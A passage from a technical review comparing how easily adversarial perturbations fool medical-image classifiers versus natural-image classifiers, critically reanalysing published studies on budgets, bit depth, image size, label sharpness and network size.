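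| Chest X-ray ResNet-50 | PGD, 20 steps | Any wrong answer (2 classes) | 0.3, or 0.15 | 0.6% |
| Inception v3 | Carlini-Wagner | Any wrong answer (1,000 classes) | 1 | About 15% or less (estimate) |
| Inception v3 | BIM, 2 or 3 steps | Any wrong answer | 2 | 31.4% |
| Inception v3 | Least-likely-class, 2 or 3 steps | Aimed at one class, any error counts | 2 | 23.3% |
| Inception v3 | Least-likely-class, 10 steps | Aimed at one class, any error counts | 8 | 1.8% |
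| ResNeXt-50 | PGD, 10 steps | Any error counts | Up to 2.6 | Below 10% |

The percentages are not all calculated over the same set of images. Kurakin and colleagues counted all images, including the roughly one-fifth that Inception v3 got wrong without any attack. The medical rows and the Carlini-Wagner row appear to count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. Calculated that way, BIM's 31.4% would be about 40%.

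The medical budgets have two values because Ma and colleagues do not specify whether they apply to a 0-to-1 scale or to their networks' inputs, which ran from −1 to 1. On the latter scale, 1/255 is half a grey level. Kurakin and colleagues stated their budgets in grey levels, and Carlini and Wagner used a 0-to-1 scale. If Ma and colleagues applied their budgets to the networks' inputs, the medical networks are twice as fragile as they would be if the budgets applied to a 0-to-1 scale. This is the only mismatch that may have hidden part of a real gap between medical and ImageNet classifiers.

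The number of classes is harder to correct for. Other things being equal, an ImageNet network should be easier to attack than a two-class medical network, because the attacker can succeed with any of 999 wrong classes instead of only one. Ma and colleagues argue in their accepted version that networks with more classes are more vulnerable, and they cite work on natural images, including ImageNet, that found the same. That argument fits poorly with their claim that a two-class medical network is much easier to attack than an ImageNet one.

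Even when an attack on ImageNet has to reach an average target class, Carlini and Wagner's average perturbation is 1.5 grey levels, far below 8. This is arguably a fairer comparison with medical attacks than an untargeted attack, which can succeed on ImageNet by making the classifier mistake one sled dog for another, a trivial error compared with mistaking a melanoma for a benign lesion.

Part of the apparent gap may also come from the weaker attacks used on natural images. Ma and colleagues attacked the medical networks using PGD with 20 small steps at every budget, while Kurakin and colleagues' attacks at 2/255 took two or three steps of one whole pixel level each.

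### Rounding and bit depth

An 8-bit file stores only whole grey levels, so if an attack changes every pixel of an 8-bit image by less than half a level, saving the result restores the original image. Ma and colleagues' budget of 0.3/255 is below this limit on either pixel scale. If their budget of 1/255 applies to the −1 to 1 range, it is exactly half a level, and whether the change survives depends on how the software rounds ties.

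An attacker who needs an 8-bit file can work in whole levels from the start. When rounding spoiled an attack, Carlini and Wagner changed one pixel value at a time, always to another whole level, until the attack worked again, and this search never failed. Under the linear formula for the flipping threshold, working in whole levels should usually be possible, because moving only the 30% of values with the steepest gradients by one full level reduces the margin by at least 0.3 · ‖g‖₁, the reduction from moving every value by 0.3 of a level.

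8-bit files store pixel values in whole grey levels, so a network with a threshold of 0.3 grey levels and one with a threshold of 0.9 both need a change of one level. The first network is still more fragile when its inputs aren't rounded, but the L∞ distance between saved images doesn't capture this difference.

Many X-ray, CT and MRI files can store smaller changes than 8-bit images can, because they use 12 or 16 bits per pixel. Each 8-bit level corresponds to about 16 levels in a 12-bit file and 257 in a 16-bit file. A change of a quarter of an 8-bit level is therefore about four levels in a 12-bit file and 64 in a 16-bit file, so it is kept when the file is saved. In a 12-bit file, rounding removes changes smaller than half a level, or about 0.03/255.

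A perturbation finer than one 8-bit step reaches the network only if the software passes on the scan's full bit depth, because converting the scan to 8 bits rounds the values again. Radiology software also often stretches a narrow band of stored values over the whole grey scale, which makes a change within that band larger at the network's input than in the file. Fundus and dermoscopy images are normally 8-bit colour pictures, so the extra depth doesn't help an attacker on two of Ma and colleagues' three tasks.

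### What is left of the gap

In the original comparison, the perturbation needed to fool a classifier was above 8/255 for natural images and below 1/255 for medical images, a gap of at least eightfold. But an untargeted attack on Inception v3 needs only about one grey level (1/255) on natural images, and that may be the smallest value the measurement could give. The remaining difference is small and uncertain. Attacks fooled the medical networks almost completely at a nominal 1/255, but may have failed on up to 15% of the ImageNet images at one grey level.

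A real gap is more plausible for the chest X-ray network. PGD fooled it on more than 99% of images at 0.3/255, so a typical image must need an even smaller perturbation. If ImageNet images typically need a full grey level, this network is at least three times as fragile, or nearly seven times if the budget was on the −1 to 1 scale. If they typically need a quarter of a level or less, as CIFAR-10 images did with an undefended ResNet-50, most or all of the gap could disappear. The chest X-ray network also probably missed most pneumothorax cases, so it does not represent medical classifiers in general well.

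To settle the matter, someone has to attack both kinds of network below one grey level, with the following things matched:

- **Goal and classes.** Both attacks should accept any wrong answer, or both should aim at a target chosen by the same rule. Ideally both networks have the same number of classes, which is easy to arrange by training a natural-image network on two.
- **Attack.** The loss, the step size relative to the budget, the number of steps and the number of random starts should be the same, and the attack should be strong enough that further effort changes little. Even 100 steps of PGD can fall short: *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists a defended wide ResNet that kept 48.4% accuracy under 100-step PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack.
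- **Budgets.** These should be in grey levels of the same image range, with rounding applied to both sets of images or to neither. One budget is not enough. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tests at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255 to show how accuracy declines as the budget grows. Undefended networks need the same treatment at fractions of a level, because two networks that both score 0% can't be ranked.
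- **Statistic.** A median threshold should be compared with a median, and a 99% success point with a 99% success point. Both should cover only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.
- **Networks.** Architecture, pretraining, image size and training procedure should be the same, with no defence on either side. Clean accuracy and the balance between classes should be similar, since both can affect the margins.

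## What happens when medical and natural-image models are attacked side by side?

Ma and colleagues attacked only medical networks. Two later studies trained medical and non-medical networks under one protocol and attacked both. In the first, fooling the medical networks took perturbations roughly 8 to 13 times smaller than fooling a CIFAR-10 network did, but the medical images were much larger and two of the three medical tasks were much harder. The second study matched image size, number of classes and amount of training data. Attacks still did more damage to the medical networks, but the study's measure of damage doesn't show how small a perturbation was enough to fool them.

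### Five networks under the same attacks

In *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, later published in *JCO Clinical Cancer Informatics*, Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned VGG16, a 16-layer pretrained network, on five datasets. For the three medical datasets, the network had to tell cancer from non-cancer in 2,600 lung nodules on CT, 1,696 breast lesions on mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions on MRI. The comparison sets were CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits.

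They attacked all five networks with FGSM, BIM and PGD. The table gives accuracy in per cent under PGD, which took ten steps of size ε/4.

| Budget (ε) | CT | Mammography | MRI | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.41 | 76.43 | 93.64 | 99.13 | 86.13 |
| 0.001 | 41.84 | 45.36 | 61.36 | 99.06 | 85.29 |
| 0.002 | 26.92 | 27.68 | 24.32 | 99.05 | 81.93 |
| 0.004 | 25.64 | 23.93 | 6.36 | 99.01 | 71.90 |
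| 0.006 | 25.64 | 23.57 | 6.36 | 98.92 | 59.98 |

The attacks needed a budget above 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.07 on MNIST to make the other two networks misclassify most images. Joel and colleagues, like Ma and colleagues, concluded that medical models were much more susceptible.

The pixel scale is uncertain here too, because the paper describes normalising the pixels to unit variance but also gives their permitted range as 0 to 1. On a 0-to-1 scale, 0.004 is about one grey level. On normalised values it would be far less. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who also normalised CIFAR-10, multiply by 0.2 to convert back to the 0-to-1 scale, which would make 0.004 about a fifth of a grey level. The conversion would also vary with each dataset's contrast, so the same budget would allow different changes in grey level in different datasets. The calculations below assume the 0-to-1 scale.

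### What the lowest accuracies mean

Accuracy stopped falling at 6.36% on MRI and 23.57% on mammography, exactly the share of images each network had misclassified before the attack. An attack that pushes a two-class network away from the true label should drive accuracy to zero, because it can't correct a wrong answer. This attack almost certainly pushed each network away from its own answer instead, which corrects wrong answers as well as spoiling right ones. The 6.36% and 23.57% would then be images that the attack corrected.

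A follow-up paper supports this reading. In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) ran BIM at 0.004 on the same three medical datasets and reported accuracy on the clean and attacked images together. If the attack flipped every answer, the network would be right about exactly one version of each image, and its combined accuracy would be 50%. The reported accuracy was 50.58% on CT, 50.18% on mammography and 50.00% on MRI.

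At a budget of 0.004, the attack flipped nearly every answer on all three medical tasks, consistent with the near-zero accuracies Ma and colleagues found at about the same budget. The gap between 25.6% on CT and 6.4% on MRI comes almost entirely from the difference in clean accuracy. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* quotes these figures as a measure of each model's instability, but they would rank the three the wrong way round. At budgets of 0.001 and 0.002, before the attack had flipped nearly every answer, the MRI network was the hardest to fool.

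The same reasoning gives a rough median flipping threshold for each medical network. If right and wrong answers flip equally often, a two-class network is at 50% accuracy when half its answers have flipped, whatever its starting accuracy. Interpolating between the table's rows puts that point at a budget of about 0.0008 on CT, 0.0009 on mammography and 0.0013 on MRI, or between a fifth and a third of a grey level.

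### Easy tasks and hard ones

The CT and mammography networks got about a quarter of clean images wrong, while guessing would get half wrong with balanced classes. Networks this inaccurate probably have small margins, which alone would make them easier to fool.

Joel and colleagues' own data show this. They identified the fifth of the test images whose classifications flipped most easily, at perturbation budgets below 0.0003 on CT, 0.00025 on mammography and 0.0006 on MRI. Excluding these images raised clean accuracy from 75.41% to 81.31% on CT and from 93.64% to 98.82% on MRI. These figures imply that, before any attack, the CT network misclassified roughly 48% of the most fragile images, compared with 19% of the rest. It was therefore close to guessing on many of the easily flipped images. For MRI, the error rates were about 27% and 1%.

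The medical data also had only two classes, while CIFAR-10 had ten. Having more classes should, if anything, have made the CIFAR-10 network easier to fool, so correcting for this difference would widen the gap.

Training also differed. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, 15 times as many as the largest medical set, and Joel and colleagues allowed up to 200 passes through the CT data but only 60 through CIFAR-10 and 20 through MNIST. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that continuing to train after the loss has reached its minimum can improve accuracy slightly but severely damages robustness. They also found that gradients were much larger on test images than on training images, and that the gap grew during training. Long training on a small dataset is therefore a plausible cause of fragility in any image classifier, medical or not, but its effect can't be separated from those of the other differences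 in Joel and colleagues' study.

### How much image size could explain

The largest confound is image size. The CT and MRI networks took images of 224 by 224 pixels and the mammography network took 116 by 116, while the CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks took 32 by 32.

A single output connected directly to d pixel values shows why this matters. Developers usually start training from random weights with a variance of 1/d, so that the size of the output doesn't depend on the number of inputs. Each weight is then typically about 1/√d. An attack that moves every value by ε in the worst direction makes all the effects add up, and changes the output by about

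ε · d · (1/√d) = ε · √d

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reason that the gradient norm grows with √d, where d is the input dimension, while the margin stays about the same. The perturbation size needed to flip a prediction therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, which is their square-root rule.

To test whether the gradient norm still grows with image size after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels across to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained one network for each size, all with the same number of weights. The enlarged images contain no new information, and accuracy was the same at every size. Yet the gradient norm grew in proportion to √d, and the networks for larger images were easier to fool. They found essentially the same dependence when they shrank large ImageNet pictures from 12 classes. Adversarial training weakened the dependence and, when strong enough,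 removed it.

A larger image doesn't have to cause this. A network could average the copies of each pixel, which would spread the same total gradient over more values and leave the threshold unchanged, but ordinary training didn't produce such a network.

Among Joel and colleagues' networks, an input of 224 × 224 × 3 has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as the 3,072 in an input of 32 × 32 × 3. The square root of 49 is 7, so with equal margins the flipping threshold of the network with the larger inputs should be about a seventh of the other's. For square images with the same number of colour channels, the factor is the ratio of the widths, which for mammography is 116/32, or about 3.6.

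The next table compares this prediction with the measured gap, taking the CIFAR-10 median as 0.01.

| Medical network | Clean accuracy | Median threshold | CIFAR-10 threshold is larger by | Factor predicted from image size | Factor left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 75% | 0.0008 | 13 | 7 | 1.9 |
| Mammography | 76% | 0.0009 | 12 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| MRI | 94% | 0.0013 | 8 | 7 | 1.1 |

Image size alone would account for nearly the whole gap on MRI. The unexplained part of the gap is larger on CT and mammography, the two tasks with low clean accuracy and probably small margins. These numbers are rough because the medians are interpolated between widely spaced budgets, and the CIFAR-10 figure could be off by a quarter or more in either direction. Joel and colleagues put it above 0.01, but extending the trend in their table gives just under 0.008.

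The factor of 7 is also a prediction for these networks, not a measurement. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested small networks trained from scratch, whereas VGG16 started with filters learned from ImageNet. Input size also changes VGG16's structure, because its convolutional layers pass 25,088 values to the first fully connected layer for a 224-pixel image but only 512 for a 32-pixel one. Retraining the CIFAR-10 network on images enlarged to 224 pixels would have tested the explanation directly.

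The two non-medical networks also differed from each other. Attacks on the MNIST network needed a budget about seven times as large as attacks on the CIFAR-10 network. Image size can't explain this, because both networks took images 32 pixels across. Digits are nearly pure black and white, so small changes in grey level matter less to them. Robustness also varies widely among networks trained on the same pictures. The undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 described earlier had a median threshold of only 0.001 under BIM, about the same as Joel and colleagues' medical networks. If it had been the control, there would have been almost no gap between the medical and non-medical networks.

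### Eleven datasets with size and classes matched

Konz and Mazurowski (2024) meet far more of the conditions for a fair comparison in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*. They mainly study why networks make more errors on new medical images than on new natural ones, and the attacks are a secondary experiment. Their seven medical datasets are all radiology, covering MRI of the brain, breast and prostate, CT of the brain, and X-rays of the chest, the knee and other bones and joints. The four datasets they call natural are ImageNet, CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers.

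They turned every dataset into a two-class task with equal numbers of images in each class. For the natural datasets, they drew two classes at random and averaged the results over five such pairs. They resized all images to 224 by 224 pixels and used between 500 and 1,750 for training and 750 for testing. They trained six networks on each dataset (ResNet-18, -34 and -50, and VGG-13, -16 and -19). Each was trained until it fitted its training images completely. This setup removes the differences in image size, number of classes and training-set size that make Joel and colleagues' comparison hard to interpret.

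The attack was FGSM with budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. It typically harmed medical networks more than natural-image ones. Konz and Mazurowski say this confirms Ma and colleagues' finding. The result is the best evidence so far of a real difference, at least for radiology, but the experiment has three weaknesses.

One limitation of Konz and Mazurowski's comparison is that its main results give the average rise in the loss under attack, which is different from the flipping threshold. Take two networks from the earlier threshold table, one with a margin of 2 and a gradient norm of 400, the other with a margin of 20 and a norm of 4,000. Both have a threshold of 0.005. An attack with a budget of 0.01 turns the margins into −2 and −20, and the loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), rises by 2 in the first network and by 20 in the second. The second looks ten times as fragile, although perturbations of the same size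 fool both. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that multiplying all of a network's weights by a constant affects the loss in this way without changing any decisions. Konz and Mazurowski also plot the fall in accuracy, which avoids the problem, but the correlations they tabulate are for the loss.

The medical tasks were also harder. With 1,000 training images, test loss ranged from 0.67 to 1.35 on chest X-rays, depending on the network, and from 0.40 to 0.98 on CIFAR-10. With 9,250 images, it ranged from 0.60 to 0.77 on chest X-rays and from 0.08 to 0.18 on CIFAR-10. Several of the chest X-ray networks did worse than a network that gave every image a probability of 50%, which would have a loss of 0.69. The comparison is therefore again between networks that had learned their task well and networks that had not. A network with a high loss can still get most answers right if it is very confident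 about its mistakes. In a related experiment on brain CT, a ResNet-18 with 76% accuracy had a loss of 1.29.

The third weakness is the use of a one-step attack, FGSM. The natural-image networks had lower loss, which suggests they were more confident about their correct answers, so gradient masking may have protected them more than it protected the medical networks. PGD with a margin-based loss would have ruled this out.

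### Label sharpness

Konz and Mazurowski trace the difference to a property of the datasets that they call label sharpness, which is high when images with different labels lie close together. They expect this in radiology because, intuitively, a small tumour changes the label of a breast scan from healthy to cancerous but leaves most of the image unchanged, whereas pictures of two kinds of everyday object usually differ all over.

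Formally, let y be the label of image x, either 0 or 1. Label sharpness, K, is the smallest number for which

|y₁ − y₂| ≤ K · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

holds for every pair of images in the domain. Here ‖x₁ − x₂‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. Konz and Mazurowski estimate K by taking 1,000 images, half from each class, and computing |y₁ − y₂| / ‖x₁ − x₂‖ for every pair. The largest value is the estimate. Pairs with the same label contribute zero, so the estimate is simply 1 divided by the distance between the two closest images with different labels.

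Typical values were about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the radiology datasets and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for the natural-image datasets. The closest pairs of images with different labels were therefore about 4,000 apart in the radiology datasets and 10,000 apart in the natural-image datasets.

Distances this large are impossible on the 0-to-1 pixel scale the paper states, where two images with 150,528 values each can be at most √150,528, or about 388, apart. On a 0-to-255 scale the maximum is about 99,000, so distances of 4,000 and 10,000 are possible. The example that Konz and Mazurowski publish with their code also suggests a 0-to-255 scale. For two classes of CIFAR-10 at 32 pixels, on a 0-to-1 scale, it gives a label sharpness of 0.106, or a distance of 9.4. Enlarging the images to 224 pixels by copying pixels would multiply the distance by 7, and changing to a 0-to-255 scale would multiply it by another 255. The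 distance would then be about 16,800 and the sharpness 0.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is the right order of magnitude for the published values.

The number of colour channels may exaggerate the difference between the two domains. The main estimates keep each image's original channels, and X-ray, CT and MRI images normally have one channel while colour photographs have three. Copying a grey image into three channels multiplies every distance by √3, which would raise the distance of 4,000 to about 6,900 and shrink the ratio between the domains from 2.5 to about 1.4. But Konz and Mazurowski repeated the measurement with every image converted to three channels, and report that the datasets kept the same relative positions. That would be surprising if the radiology images had started with one channel, so perhaps they already had three.

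### Are the images close enough together to matter?

An attack with a budget of 1/255 changes each of an image's 150,528 values by at most one grey level, which moves the image a Euclidean distance of at most 388 on the 0-to-255 scale. The closest radiology images with different labels are about 10 times that far apart, and the closest natural images with different labels about 26 times.

Even in radiology, the two classes are much farther apart than the size of a successful attack might suggest. Consider a simple classifier that stores the sampled images and gives any new image the label of the nearest stored one. To change its answer on a stored image, an attacker would have to move the image at least half the distance to the nearest image of the other class. In radiology, half that distance is 2,000, which takes a budget of at least five grey levels. The networks in Ma and colleagues'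 study failed almost completely at one level or less. The labels therefore allow a much more robust classifier, and if radiology classifiers are fragile at that scale, the cause must be how the networks behave between and around the real images.

### The argument from label sharpness to fragility

Konz and Mazurowski support the link with a theorem about the average distance from an image to the nearest one that changes the network's answer. This is the average flipping threshold for a perfect attack. They argue that a lower bound on this average scales as 1/K. The proof has three steps.

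1. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that if the network's scores never change faster than a rate L per unit of distance, no perturbation shorter than m / (√2 · L) can change the answer, where m is the margin. This is a close relative of the threshold formula, with the steepest slope anywhere in place of the gradient at the image.
2. With enough training data, every new image lies close to a training image, where the network's output matches the label. Between two real images, the output can then change only about as fast as the labels do. So L approaches K.
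3. Putting K in place of L gives a bound of m / (√2 · K). If the average margin is treated as a constant, the bound is proportional to 1/K.

The result is only a lower bound. High label sharpness weakens the guarantee, but a network with a weak guarantee may still be robust. How loose the bound is depends on the slope used to compute it. For an ordinary trained network, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that the smallest perturbation found by DeepFool was only about twice the size guaranteed by the network's actual steepest slope. When they used a provable upper limit on the slope instead, the guarantee was about 80 times too small. A bound based on the true slope can therefore be informative.

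The proof fails at its second step, which limits how much the output changes from one real image to another. Konz and Mazurowski acknowledge in a footnote that their smoothness assumptions do not include attacked images. But the first step needs a limit that holds everywhere, because an attack moves the image in directions in which real images don't vary. The proof uses the same symbol for both limits without showing that they are equal.

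The published numbers suggest that, away from the real images, the outputs of Konz and Mazurowski's radiology networks changed much faster than the labels did. Suppose a network's output, which runs from 0 to 1, changed no faster than the labels, at 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ per unit of distance. A perturbation of 2/255 has a length of at most 776, so it could move the output by at most 0.19, and any image classified with more than 69% confidence would be safe. But Konz and Mazurowski found that FGSM with this budget made the predictions "completely unreliable".

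Treating the average margin as a constant is also a problem. Datasets with sharper labels are harder to learn, according to Konz and Mazurowski, so networks trained on them may well have smaller margins. Even if the theorem's conclusion were right, smaller margins could explain part of the effect attributed to label sharpness.

Another mismatch is that Tsuzuku and colleagues' result uses straight-line distance, while the attacks limit the change to each pixel. For an image with n values, a guarantee of r in straight-line distance becomes a guarantee of at least r/√n in per-pixel change. The mismatch is harmless if all the networks' inputs had the same number of channels, because n was then the same for all of them.

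### Do sharper labels go with more damage?

The association could be real even if the theorem fails. Konz and Mazurowski computed the correlation between label sharpness and the rise in loss under attack for each network and budget. Over all eleven datasets, the correlation was always positive, ranging from 0.18 for ResNet-34 at 8/255 to 0.77 for ResNet-18 at 1/255. It weakened for nearly every network as the budget grew.

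A pooled correlation like this can arise from differences between the two groups alone. If radiology datasets have sharper labels and their networks are also more fragile for some other reason, such as harder tasks, label sharpness and fragility will correlate across the whole collection even if neither affects the other. Correlations within each group can check for this. Konz and Mazurowski report them in an appendix, and the table shows them for a budget of 2/255.

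| Network | All 11 datasets | 7 radiology datasets | 4 natural datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.70 | 0.53 | −0.42 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.37 | 0.01 | −0.37 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.48 | 0.28 | −0.41 |
| VGG-13 | 0.47 | 0.57 | −0.42 |
| VGG-16 | 0.64 | 0.71 | −0.41 |
| VGG-19 | 0.61 | 0.57 | −0.36 |

Among the natural datasets, sharper labels went with less damage, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The correlation is negative for every network at every budget, between −0.24 and −0.66. Within radiology, the results depend on the type of network. For the three VGGs the correlation stays between 0.49 and 0.71 at all budgets, which is the study's best support for the theory. For ResNet-34 it falls from 0.26 at the smallest budget to −0.23 at the largest, and for ResNet-50 from 0.43 to 0.04.

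These correlations are all weak evidence. With seven datasets, a correlation has to reach about 0.75 to pass the usual 5% significance test, and none of the radiology correlations does. With four datasets, it has to reach 0.95. The natural-image correlations are also noisy because each dataset's label sharpness is averaged over 25 random pairs of classes, while the networks were trained on only five pairs.

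### Skin lesions, and a test on the same images

Konz and Mazurowski also tried a dataset of skin-lesion photographs, where the task was to recognise melanocytic naevi (common moles). Its label sharpness was about 10⁻⁴, at the upper end of the natural datasets and below every radiology dataset. They predicted that its networks would be more robust than the radiology networks and less robust than the natural-image ones. This was true for some of the six networks, but for the others the skin-lesion result was close to the natural-image results.

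This matters for the wider claim because dermoscopy was one of Ma and colleagues' three medical tasks. One dataset is not much evidence, but it suggests that the difference Konz and Mazurowski found may be between radiology and colour photographs, with some medical images belonging with the photographs. If so, their study gives little support to a claim about medical images in general.

A more convincing test of label sharpness would keep the images and change only the labels. Konz and Mazurowski came close to running one. For the same collection of brain CT scans, they measured a label sharpness of 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ for detecting any bleeding and 1.45 × 10⁻⁴ for detecting one type, epidural bleeding. They trained all six networks on each task. Accuracy was 73% to 76% on the first and 80% to 85% on the second, which fits their view that sharper labels make a task harder to learn. However, they didn't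 report attacks on the resulting twelve models. If the models trained to detect any bleeding had been easier to fool, image type could not have been the reason, though the difference in clean accuracy would still have needed an explanation.

### Recent work without a natural-image control

Newer robustness papers have done little to fill the gap. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* observes that most existing work has not systematically explored how dataset characteristics affect attacks. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) applies FGSM and ten-step PGD to small networks trained from scratch on seven datasets, but all seven come from MedMNIST, a benchmark of small biomedical images. It also averages its robustness scores over several perturbation budgets, which hides the budget at which each network starts to fail.

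A benchmark like this would be a good place to add a control: the same small networks trained on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with equal numbers of images. This would remove most of the confounds in Joel and colleagues' study and take very little compute. MedMNIST images can be as small as 28 by 28 pixels, nearly the same size as CIFAR-10's, so by the square-root rule image size would change the thresholds by only about 14%. Clean accuracy would be harder to match, but an experimenter could try pairs of similar classes, such as cats and dogs, until one was about as difficult to classify as the medical images.

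## Are the networks too large for the task?

Konz and Mazurowski looked for the cause of fragility in the datasets, but Ma and colleagues mostly attributed it to the networks, which they thought were too large for diagnostic tasks. Their explanation holds only if diagnosis depends on fairly simple patterns, standard networks have far more capacity than they need to learn those patterns, and the spare capacity makes a network's output change steeply with its input. Other researchers have produced good evidence that small networks can learn the tasks and that large ones have spare capacity. The evidence for the third condition is much weaker. Ma and colleagues supported it by citing Mądry and colleagues, who found in their experiments that wider networks were more robust.

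### Evidence of spare capacity

In *Transfusion* (2019), Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues compared standard ImageNet networks with CBR, a family of small, plain convolutional networks. They trained both kinds to detect diabetic retinopathy in fundus photographs and five conditions in chest X-rays. The table shows results for networks trained from random weights.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Retinopathy AUC (%) | ImageNet top-5 accuracy (%) |
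|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 | 96.4 | 92.0 |
| CBR-LargeT | 8.5 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| CBR-Small | 2.1 | 95.7 | 67.6 |
| CBR-Tiny | 1.1 | 95.8 | 73.5 |

CBR-Tiny has about a twentieth of ResNet-50's parameters and does far worse on ImageNet, but it almost matches ResNet-50 on retinopathy. On chest X-rays, it is slightly better than ResNet-50 at detecting atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) and about three points worse at detecting pleural effusion (fluid around the lung).

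Raghu and colleagues also found that ResNet-50's lowest layers changed little during training, even when they started from random weights, whereas those of the small networks changed a lot. They took this as a further sign that ResNet-50 is larger than the task needs. But they studied accuracy and pretraining and did not attack any of the networks, so their results can't show that the spare capacity does harm.

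### Five networks on three medical tasks

The most direct test comes from Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*. They trained CBR-LargeT and ResNets with 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers on three public datasets:

- 5,863 chest X-rays, labelled pneumonia or normal
- about 17,800 dermoscopy images, labelled melanoma or not
- 84,495 OCT images in four classes, three of them diseases of the retina

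All images were 224 by 224 pixels. The team gave every network ordinary training from random weights and repeated this ten times with different splits of the data. They then attacked about 150 test images per class with FGSM and 20-step PGD, targeting the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

The paper gives no unit for its budgets, which run from 0.01 to 10. The pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so the budgets are almost certainly in grey levels. The table shows average accuracy as a percentage.

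| Dataset and budget | Attack | CBR-LargeT | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, 1 | None | 96.4 | 97.4 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 96.9 |
| | FGSM | 88.8 | 24.6 | 15.1 | 5.8 | 9.4 |
| | PGD | 88.4 | 15.1 | 7.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Dermoscopy, 0.1 | None | 96.4 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| | FGSM | 92.8 | 66.3 | 49.4 | 53.2 | 49.1 |
| | PGD | 92.6 | 53.3 | 38.2 | 41.8 | 43.6 |
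| OCT, 2 | None | 96.3 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| | FGSM | 88.6 | 63.9 | 63.0 | 67.9 | 68.7 |
| | PGD | 78.4 | 55.9 | 35.2 | 38.0 | 36.1 |

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that more complex networks are less robust, and they advise medical developers who lack the means to defend a model to choose the smallest network that is accurate enough.

CBR-LargeT was clearly the hardest to fool, and under PGD ResNet-8 came second on all three tasks. But under FGSM on OCT, ResNet-32 and ResNet-50 both kept more accuracy than ResNet-8. Under PGD on dermoscopy, ResNet-50 kept slightly more accuracy than ResNet-32, which kept more than ResNet-20. These differences are probably noise, since the standard deviation across the ten runs was about 15 points for both ResNet-32 and ResNet-50. So the PGD results support the claim that the two shallowest networks are more robust, but not that robustness declines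 steadily with size.

The table shows results at the budgets where the study found the largest gaps between the most and least robust networks.

The clean accuracies also probably contain an error. Each of the four ResNets has the same average accuracy on dermoscopy as on OCT, to two decimal places, although the spreads differ. Someone most likely copied one row into the other. If so, for one of the two datasets, the published figures don't show that the networks were equally accurate.

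### What "complexity" means here

Rodriguez and colleagues call CBR-LargeT the least complex of the five networks, but they don't report parameter counts for any of them. They describe CBR-LargeT as having five convolutional layers with 7-by-7 filters, starting with 32 filters and doubling the number at each layer. That works out to about 8.5 million parameters, in line with Raghu and colleagues' count.

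The size of the ResNets is harder to establish. In a later dissertation, *Toward Security and Privacy Enhanced Deep Neural Networks*, Rodriguez (2023) says that they started from a public version of the standard ImageNet ResNet-50, with layers removed to make the smaller networks. ResNet-50 would then have about 23.6 million parameters, nearly three times as many as CBR-LargeT.

However, the depths of 8, 20, 32 and 50 also fit a much smaller family of ResNets designed for CIFAR-10. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced ResNets, gives these networks 6n + 2 layers, so the four depths correspond to n = 1, 3, 5 and 8. *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View* (2017) reports 755,802 parameters for the 50-layer version, and its counts for other depths suggest about 75,000 for the 8-layer version. If Rodriguez and colleagues used this family, their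 "simplest" network had 11 times as many parameters as their most complex one, and the study is evidence that more parameters go with more robustness.

The study mainly varies depth, but CBR-LargeT also differs from the ResNets in having larger filters, a pooling step after every layer and no residual connections (shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output). Any of these could affect the input gradient. Comparing the ResNets with each other is cleaner, because only the number of layers is meant to change. In that comparison, ResNet-8 accounts for almost all of the advantage.

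### Did the attacks work properly?

Rodriguez and colleagues don't report any check for gradient masking. They used neither AutoAttack nor a gradient-free attack, and they did not test perturbations transferred from another network. CBR-LargeT's 88-point lead on chest X-rays needs at least one of these checks, because a failed attack would produce the same number.

There are still some reasons to believe the result. The attacks were targeted, which avoids the kind of masking that Croce and Hein found in overconfident networks. PGD also did at least as much damage as FGSM in every medical comparison. On CBR-LargeT, the two attacks gave nearly the same result for chest X-rays and dermoscopy, as they would if the network were close to linear over such small distances.

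The dissertation gives more cause for concern. On ten-class CIFAR-10 at a budget of one grey level, FGSM reduced the plain network's accuracy to 76.4%, while PGD left it at 84.0%. For ResNet-8 the figures were 66.1% and 76.0%. PGD is the stronger attack, so it should not do less damage at the same budget. It probably did less because it pushes the image towards a distant class, while FGSM's cruder single step may land on a nearer wrong answer. These PGD figures therefore probably overstate robustness when there are more than two classes, including on OCT, which has four. On CIFAR-10 they overstated it most for the small networks.

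### Decision boundaries on a flattened map

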